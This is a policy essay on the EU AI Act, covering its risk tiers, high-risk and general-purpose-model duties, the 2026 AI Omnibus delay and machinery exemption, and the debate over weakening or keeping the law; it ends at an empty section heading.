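# The EU AI Act: Is It Good Policy, and Will It Be Weakened or Delayed?

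## What the AI Act requires and what the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It works much like product-safety law. A company may sell an AI system in the EU only if the system meets the rules for its type, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, adopted it in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts this binding law with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere.

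The Act's duties were to start in stages up to August 2027. The European Parliament and Council amended the law for the first time before the largest group of duties had started. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the AI Omnibus and took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping face images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and (with narrow exceptions) live facial recognition by police in public places.

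High-risk systems are the next tier below the bans, and companies may sell and use them only if they meet a long list of duties. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or policing. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy.

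The next level imposes only transparency duties. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. Everything else, which is most AI software, faces almost no new rules.

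According to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for breaching a duty on high-risk AI systems.

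### A CV-screening tool under the high-risk rules

Annex III of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". One example is software that compares applications with the job description and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The European Commission uses almost exactly this tool as an example in its guidance. It classes the tool as high-risk, even though recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

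Not all hiring software counts as high-risk. The maker of a program that only files the contents of CVs in a searchable database, schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership can claim an exemption, because the Act treats these as narrow procedural tasks. A maker cannot use the exemption if its system profiles people. A program that helps candidates polish their own CVs falls outside the high-risk category altogether. The Commission's examples distinguish tools that materially influence who gets picked from tools that don't.

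Most of the work falls on the maker, whom the Act calls the provider. Before selling the tool it must:

- run a risk-management process that covers the tool's whole life;
- train and test it on relevant, representative data and examine that data for bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and build in automatic logs;
- design the tool so that a person can understand, oversee and override it;
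- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep a quality-management system.

The maker of the CV tool then checks its own work, because among Annex III systems only biometric ones can need an outside certifier. It signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark (also used on toys and kettles), and enters the tool in a public EU database. After the sale, it has to monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. A maker that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written for these duties) is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. These standards are late, which became the main official reason for delay.

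To check the tool for bias against applicants of a certain ethnicity or with a disability, the maker may need data on ethnicity and disability, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The Act lets the maker process such data under strict access controls if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, but the maker must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The AI Omnibus extended this permission to employers and to makers of systems that are not high-risk.

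The Act calls the employer a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists its duties. The employer must follow the tool's instructions for use and assign a competent person with real authority to oversee it. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the tool and alert the maker and the authorities. Before using the tool at the workplace, it must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers, and it must tell applicants that the tool is helping to judge them. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. A public employer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and may not use a tool that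 is missing from the EU database.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, and until then job applicants rely on data-protection and equality law. Even after that date, the duties will not cover many tools already in use. If a maker lawfully sells a single copy before the date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Makers update hiring software all the time, so the exemption's effect on it depends on which changes authorities come to regard as significant.

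### General-purpose models and the dispute of 2023

The 2021 proposal regulated uses and had no rules for models without a fixed use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 Parliament voted to add binding duties for what people then called foundation models. These are large models, trained on broad data, that other companies build products on.

In November 2023, weeks before negotiations were due to end, France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating AI models by law. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that risk lies in how people apply a model and that the law should cover only applications. For the models, they wanted codes of conduct, with no penalties at the start, under which developers would publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and where it fails. France and Germany each had a national developer to consider, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph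 Alpha in Heidelberg, and both companies lobbied for lighter rules. The counterargument was that if only applications carry duties, a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model has to answer for defects that only the model's developer can see or repair.

Open-source developers publish models for anyone to download, often for free and without knowing who will use them. In July 2023 a group that included GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and EleutherAI asked legislators to clarify that posting AI components in a public repository does not by itself trigger the Act, and to scale any duties for foundation models so that small and non-profit developers could meet them.

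Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Every provider has a modest set of duties, and providers of the most capable models have a heavier set. The deal also kept codes, as a way for providers to show that they comply with these duties, which carry fines. This gave codes a much smaller role than the three governments had asked for. Open-source developers got a partial exemption.

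The modest set contains four main duties, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page shows. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, ready for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

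Open models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute them and the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Recital 104, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that openness can replace transparency paperwork but is not enough to excuse a model that presents a systemic risk. Open-source advocates also got much of what they wanted on repositories, since the recitals state that making components available there does not in itself count as monetising them. Finished systems under open licences fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency duties, so an open-source CV-screening tool would not be exempt because it is high-risk.

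The heavier set applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 51, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough threshold of 10^23, a hundred times lower, for counting as a general-purpose model at all. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that a training run at the upper threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies made such models.

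A compute threshold is convenient because a developer knows how much compute it plans to use before it knows what the model will be able to do. It is also crude, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology changes, and a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model should not be classified this way.

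Providers in this class must notify the Commission. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises their four extra duties: evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers. The third, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply, while those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. However, the AI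 Omnibus states that such codes give no presumption of conformity, which can come only from a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

By late 2025, the standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities that were to supervise those systems. The European Commission responded on 19 November 2025 by proposing the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Niestadt (2026) goes through the proposal point by point in a briefing for members of Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The proposal would mainly tie the start of high-risk duties to the Commission's confirmation that standards or other compliance tools were available. The duties would begin six months after that confirmation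 for Annex III systems (2 December 2027 at the latest) and twelve months after it for Annex I systems (2 August 2028 at the latest).

Parliament and Council dropped the mechanism and turned the two backstops into fixed dates. Companies gained certainty because the dates don't depend on a Commission decision, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready early. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will apply anyway, as they would have under the proposal, unless legislators amend the Act again.

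Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators missed a late April 2026 target because they disagreed about Annex I products. They reached agreement on 7 May. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

| Outcome | Subject | Commission's proposal | Final AI Omnibus |
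|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) | Movable date, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Deferred | Annex I systems (originally 2 August 2027) | Movable date, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Deferred | Machine-readable marks, for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | Six months' grace | Four months' grace, to 2 December 2026 |
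| Narrowed | Machinery | No move out of the Act's main regime | Moves to the EU's machinery law |
| Narrowed | AI literacy of staff | Duty passes from companies to governments and the Commission | Companies keep a softer duty |
| Rejected | Registration of systems that makers judge not to be high-risk | Ends | Stays, with a shorter form |
| Added | "Nudifier" tools and child sexual abuse material | Nothing | New ban from 2 December 2026 |

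The machinery change, for which Germany had pushed, is the largest cut in the Act's scope. AI in machines now falls almost entirely under the separate Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. On paper, this keeps the same level of protection, but whether it does in practice depends on rules the Commission has yet to draft. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duties in the Act. Whether protection holds there also depends on what the Commission writes.

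Parliament and the Council also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The 2026 amendment weakened companies' duty to promote AI literacy, which the Commission had proposed removing. The original Article 4 required companies that make or use AI to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about it. Under the final text, companies must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Niestadt reports that the savings the Commission advertised for the whole package were estimated at up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, was to come from the literacy change, which legislators accepted only in part.

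The amendment kept a registration requirement that the Commission had wanted to remove. A maker whose system falls in an Annex III field but who claims an exemption, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task, must still enter it in the public database. The maker no longer has to summarise its grounds there or list the countries where it sells the system. The public will see which condition the maker relies on but not its reasoning, though authorities can ask for the full assessment.

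The new ban covers any system that can produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, if that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Besides apps made for undressing people in photographs, this could include a general image generator with weak filters. The ban applies to users only if they set out to make such material.

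The AI Omnibus also strengthened enforcement in one respect. The AI Office, the Commission department that already oversees general-purpose models, now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to comply.

Much of the Act kept its original dates, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026.

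On the same day, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The AI Office intends to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use the formal powers if those are not enough.

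## The case for cutting back or delaying the Act

The Act's prominent critics object to its timetable, its overlap with older product-safety laws, or the burden it adds to an already large body of EU digital rules. Few of them want Europe to have no AI law. A delay would help a company that is waiting for a technical standard, but it would do little for a manufacturer that has to comply with two laws at once.

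### Duties without specifications

The maker of a CV-screening tool must reach a suitable level of accuracy and test the tool on representative data, but the Act gives no figure for either. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Until they are published, the maker has to guess what an authority will accept, and may have to redo the work afterwards.

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for the technology industry, makes this argument in its February 2026 position paper, *AI omnibus*. It expected several standards to arrive only in late 2026 or 2027, after the original deadline. It said companies typically need at least twelve months after a standard becomes official to build it into their products and procedures. Small firms with few legal staff depend on standards the most. Many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would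 enforce the rules.

Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, accepted the blame on behalf of public authorities. "It's our fault if we're not ready", she told Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, said that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short (Andrews, *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*).

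This is the critics' strongest argument, and by spring 2026 Parliament, Council and Commission all accepted that the high-risk duties had to be delayed. But the argument justifies only a delay, and the prospect of one made the problem worse. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said in June 2025 that the debate had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, described a "vicious circle" in which governments put off appointing authorities because a pause might be coming.

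### Two laws for one product

A scanner that uses AI to flag tumours already has to meet the EU's medical-device law, which requires risk management, clinical evidence and usually an outside certifier. The AI Act adds its own high-risk duties because medical devices are in Section A of Annex I. Those duties don't apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to work them into each product's own safety law.

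Manufacturers say that Section A makes them do similar work twice. According to DIGITALEUROPE, certifiers approved under a product law are not necessarily able or willing to seek approval under the AI Act too, and they are already short of capacity. Manufacturers also don't know how the new AI standards will fit with the standards they already follow. The association wanted every Annex I product moved to Section B and a guarantee that sector rules would never exceed the Act's requirements.

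The association's best evidence was the Commission's December 2025 proposal to move medical devices to Section B as part of a separate package of health laws. The association argued that if two sets of rules are too much for a scanner, they are also too much for a machine tool or a radio.

Critics of this remedy fear that protection would lapse while officials rewrite one sector law after another. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned of a long regulatory vacuum and a patchwork of standards, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. The association's members earn money from certification, so it isn't neutral. Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* quotes Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee drafting the AI standards, as hoping for no structural changes to the high-risk rules, because they would undercut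 years of his committee's work. Industry's two demands therefore conflict somewhat, because restructuring the Act could delay the standards further.

### Draghi and the accumulation of rules

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the broadest case. His September 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Draghi argues that many of these laws dictate companies' practices in order to prevent harms that have not yet happened. Large companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, he says, but young European ones may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

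The report's example of such a law is the AI Act, specifically its extra duties for general-purpose models above the compute threshold, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". Draghi was blunter when he presented the report. He said "we are killing our companies" when speaking of the GDPR (the EU's privacy law) and the AI Act, according to ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024).

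The example does not fit the argument well. Few companies could afford to train a model above the threshold, and most of them were American. A young European firm is far more likely to build on such a model than to train one.

A year later, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, called the Act "another source of uncertainty". But he said that the first bans had "landed without major complications", and that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. He now objected to the high-risk stage, which he said "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. For high-risk systems, that would reverse the Act's basic method of requiring compliance before sale.

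Draghi's figures leave little doubt that Europe is behind in AI. He said that American developers produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European ones three. The 2024 report puts the EU's share of global funding for AI start-ups at 6%, against 61% for the United States. But none of the high-risk duties had started, so they can have contributed to this gap only through companies' expectations of them. The report also cites a fragmented single market, scarce venture capital and weak links between universities and business as causes. The only measured cost of regulation in the speech, a 20% rise in the cost of data, concerns the GDPR. Draghi's case for a pause rests more on a plausible fear about the high-risk rules than on evidence of their effects. A pause would also produce little of that evidence, because companies would not yet have to comply with the rules.

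### The campaign to stop the clock

By the time Draghi spoke, governments had been discussing a pause for months. Poland, which chaired Council meetings in the first half of 2025, put the idea on the agenda of a ministers' meeting in early June. The US Chamber of Commerce, in a statement by Helzer and Torres (2025), welcomed this as a formal proposal for a pause. Poland's minister, Dariusz Standerski, was more cautious, saying in remarks carried by PYMNTS that a delay "could be reasonable" but that postponing enforcement for twelve months and doing nothing in the meantime would be "in vain".

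The Czech Republic's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, went further and wanted to postpone by two years every part of the Act not yet in force. Germany said it was "very open" to a longer timetable. Spain supported simplification but resisted a pause. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks", said its digital minister, Óscar López Águeda.

Later that month, Ulf Kristersson of Sweden became the first head of government to call for a pause. His office confirmed to Privacy Daily that he would raise it with other EU leaders, and that he had called the rules "confusing" because they were arriving without common standards (*Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, 2025). He also feared that Europe would fall behind technologically, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act*. By October,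 Denmark, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal had joined the Czech Republic in supporting a pause of some parts of the Act.

On 3 July 2025, business leaders sent an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 executives as signatories that day. The list published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind the letter, later grew to 58. It includes the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies, and of the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

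The executives wanted the two-year pause to cover both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due within a month although the Commission had not yet published the Code of Practice. They also wanted to use the pause for "further simplification of the new rules", and hoped that different duties would apply when it ended.

Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, refused to sign the letter because its proposal did not go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) lists Siemens among the signatories, but it was Siemens Energy, a separate company, that signed the published letter.

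After the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, DIGITALEUROPE published a paper in February 2026 asking legislators to pass the postponement at once as a separate law and take their time over the rest. It predicted that if they handled everything together, the August deadline would force them to choose speed over quality. Besides the change to Annex I, the association wanted to end the registration duties, duplicate impact assessments, authorities' access to source code, and CE marking for software. It also wanted firmer protection for systems already on the market, and a twelve-month grace period on the transparency rules for companies that use AI as well as those that make it.

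### Merz and the exemption for machinery

The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. By then all three institutions agreed on the delay and the new dates, as Conventus Law points out, but they disagreed about industrial products. Parliament wanted to move AI in products such as machines, medical devices and toys out of the Act's direct scope, and the Council and Commission did not.

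Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly backed the manufacturers on 19 April at the Hannover industrial fair. *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (Rinke and Burger, 2026) quotes his promise to free industrial AI, where possible, from a "regulatory straightjacket". Four days later, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI.

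The talks collapsed after about twelve hours on 28 April. Parliament's centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which includes Merz's party, insisted on the exemption, while Greens and Social Democrats resisted it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green negotiator, accused Merz of holding the legislative process hostage. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs leading on the file, agreed that reducing overlap made sense but warned that moving AI under sector laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

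Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* gives the fullest account of the lobbying. As the talks entered their critical phase, Merz pressed other governments and the Commission directly, disregarding the Social Democrats in his own coalition. The Commission was firmly opposed at first but had begun to soften by the time the April session ended in deadlock. France and Italy came to support the German position before negotiators met again about a week later. The Council then had limited room to make an offer.

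On 7 May negotiators agreed to move only machinery. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* notes that they had also considered medical devices and toys. The result looks like a compromise between Parliament, which wanted a broad exemption, and the Council, which wanted none. Moving machinery gave Merz a visible gain for German industry, and the Commission's separate December proposal still offered a possible exemption for medical devices. Negotiators were also short of time, because without a deal the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August. Some governments blamed Germany for raising its demands too late to get a better result, according to Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026).

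Industry was only partly satisfied with the deal. In its statement, also titled *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery exemption but complained that medical-device makers, 95% of them small or medium-sized firms, still faced overlapping duties. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, called the postponement the "bare minimum".

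The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who has no product to sell, reached a similar verdict. She had argued before the amendment that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), published that September, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself more time. She is largely right about stand-alone systems. In December 2027 the maker of a CV-screening tool will face almost the same duties that it would have faced in August 2026. "Cosmetic" is too strong for machinery, where the legal regime did change. Her criticism also assumes that the original duties were excessive, and someone who thinks them reasonable would be glad that they survived.

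### Pressure from Washington

American governments of both parties have objected to the Act, though in different ways. Joe Biden's officials did so mostly in private. In October 2022, Euractiv reported on an unofficial paper in which the United States asked for a narrower definition of AI and lighter treatment of general-purpose systems. A year later, Bloomberg described an analysis in which the State Department warned European officials that Parliament's draft relied on vague terms and would favour the large companies that could best afford to comply.

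Donald Trump's administration made its opposition public. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" European regulation in February 2025. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In August, Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies. He named digital taxes and the laws on digital services and digital markets, but not the AI Act. The Commission replied that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the EU's sovereign right.

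The evidence that American pressure caused the delay is thin. The most direct evidence is a November 2025 Financial Times report in which a senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act and other digital laws. That shows contact, and the timing fits, but European ministers and companies had asked for the same delay for their own reasons. The Commission also postponed the high-risk rules that worried European manufacturers, and left alone the duties for general-purpose models, which Washington had attacked most directly. American pressure probably made a delay more attractive to a Commission that wanted to avoid a trade war, but the missing standards and the European campaign explain more of what it proposed.

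### Which developers signed the Code of Practice

Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, signed the Code in full in the summer of 2025. Mistral signed within weeks of joining the executives' letter that asked for the duties behind the Code to be suspended. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, but Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals or demands that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

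Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

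Google's and xAI's objections are more about copyright, disclosure and delay than about the duty to test dangerous models, so they are little evidence that developers found the safety chapter unworkable. Meta, however, objects to the Code as a whole.

### The Commission changes its position

On 4 July 2025, the day after the executives' letter, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause. This was firmer than the Commission's actual position. A month earlier, Virkkunen had told ministers that "we should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late, and Zenner described the Commission at the time as "heavily divided". According to CEPA, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, insisted that the August 2025 deadline for general-purpose models would stand, but said that officials were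 working on ways to keep the later deadlines from overburdening companies with bureaucracy.

The August 2025 duties did start on time. In September, Virkkunen announced a review of the EU's digital laws that would include the AI Act. In October, according to Stieffatre, the Commission still showed little interest in a pause. But on 19 November it proposed one for the high-risk rules.

The Commission's main reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, as Virkkunen had said in June. It argued that starting on schedule would raise companies' costs and slow innovation. It also said the proposal was part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, as Draghi had urged. The late preparations support a later date, but they don't explain why the same proposal would have ended companies' AI-literacy duty and the registration of systems whose makers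 claim an exemption, since neither depended on a missing standard. The Commission based those changes on the broader argument that European companies face too many rules.

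## The case for keeping or strengthening the Act

Most of the politicians who negotiated the AI Act think it is basically sound and want the EU to implement it. Rights groups, trade unions, AI-safety organisations and copyright holders also want it enforced, but they tend to think it is too weak and want to add to it.

### The legislators' defence

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who left Parliament in 2024, led the original negotiations for Parliament. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, Benifei says that people believe the Act obstructs innovation because the story is easy to tell. He argues that they credit the lack of rules for the success of two or three very successful companies from an unregulated market, and pay less attention to the lawsuits and accidents there, some of them fatal. Tudorache is milder, saying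 that people should view AI "with optimism, but also with clear rules", according to an Informat.ro headline on a talk to young people. That is a reason to regulate AI, but it is also compatible with delaying the Act.

Clear rules are supposed to help business by creating trust. A hospital that cannot test a diagnostic system itself may buy one more readily if the law makes the manufacturer test it. Henna Virkkunen, whose Commission had proposed the delay, made this argument in October 2026, when she said that innovation depends on the trust that good regulation builds (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Scholars disagree about it. Niestadt cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who call the Act's rules "guardrails, not barriers", and Luca Holst and colleagues, who find that some transparency requirements may affect innovation. The trust argument has the same weakness as Draghi's argument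 about burdens, since nobody can measure the effect of high-risk duties that have not started.

Defenders also dispute that regulation is the main obstacle to European AI. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) says that Europe needs more investment and its own digital infrastructure, and that deregulation could erode democratic oversight. Draghi's report also cites scarce capital as a cause, so the two agree on much of the remedy.

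A more concrete argument against delay is that it exempts more high-risk systems, because the duties largely spare systems already on sale when the duties start. Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green MEP, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that companies now have a reason to sell systems early, especially the riskier ones, which carry the most duties. A company that tested and documented its CV-screening tool for August 2026 must compete for sixteen more months with rivals that did nothing. Its work isn't wasted, because the duties have barely changed, but it paid early for compliance that its rivals can put off or, if they sell soon enough, perhaps avoid. This is still a prediction about how companies will respond to incentives.

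Margrethe Vestager, the former commissioner who steered the Act through its negotiation, warned that reopening it "way too soon" would reduce public trust, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, fears a precedent. Its *AI Omnibus deal* argues that if legislators reopen laws before they apply, powerful companies can treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

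In *The Pandora box is officially open*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, recalls warning former colleagues that if one group of products left the Act's direct scope, officials would be tempted to do the same for machinery, lifts and toys. Some thought her alarmist, but she soon heard that machinery might follow. Machinery did leave, and Lagodinsky told Euronews that this was "a first step into fragmenting AI regulation". The other products stayed, so removals have not yet spread as far as Caroli feared. But the pressure continues, and Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI listed simplified rules among the conditions for success in a plan published on 30 November 2026.

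Michael McNamara, an independent Irish MEP in the liberal group, defends the Act as someone who helped lead Parliament's work on amending it. He accepted the delay and welcomed the committee text as a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. But he told Soares that moving AI into separate product laws could hold up technical standards in those sectors, repeating the problem that had justified the delay. *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion article on the site of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly accepts "a few more months" of preparation, which is less than the sixteen-month delay, but calls a long suspension a strategic error.

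The original negotiators were least willing to compromise over general-purpose models. In March 2025, a draft of the Code of Practice made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. The signatories came from four political groups and included Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the national governments. They said the draft confused the question of which providers have extra duties with the question of which risks those providers must assess. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to answer only the first. Any provider with extra duties must assess every kind of systemic risk, including the risk that a widely used model spreads discrimination or helps someone manipulate an election.

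Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate, with a hostile administration in Washington, may have contributed to the change. The final Code requires signatories to assess four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over these. Benifei and McNamara welcomed the result as a "first level of protection" but worried about how companies would apply it, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

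### Loopholes in the original Act

Rights groups had wanted a stricter law from the start. In November 2023, Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) asked governments to effectively regulate AI in policing, migration control and national security. On 8 December, during the last round of talks, 70 groups and 34 experts signed Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), which said that governments and the security industry were pressing negotiators to trade away people's rights.

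The groups lost on several points. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for certain victims and suspects or to prevent a terrorist attack. The ban on emotion recognition protects employees and pupils, but not a suspect in a police interview or an asylum seeker at a border. Police and migration authorities also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Some secrecy makes sense, because criminals could adapt to tools they know about. But someone whom a border system wrongly marks as a risk is less likely to find out than a rejected job applicant, and often has more to lose.

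The other loophole is that a maker whose system falls in an Annex III field decides for itself whether an exemption applies, and it has an interest in deciding that one does. Public registration is the main outside check, which is why so many critics resisted the Commission's plan to end it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, supported most of the AI Omnibus but said that this decision should not stay inside the company, according to Niestadt. Legislators kept a shortened registration. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which forty organisations signed in April 2026, had asked for the full version, including the maker's reasons. Without those reasons, a journalist can find an exempt tool but can't check whether it qualifies for the exemption.

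### An amendment without an impact assessment

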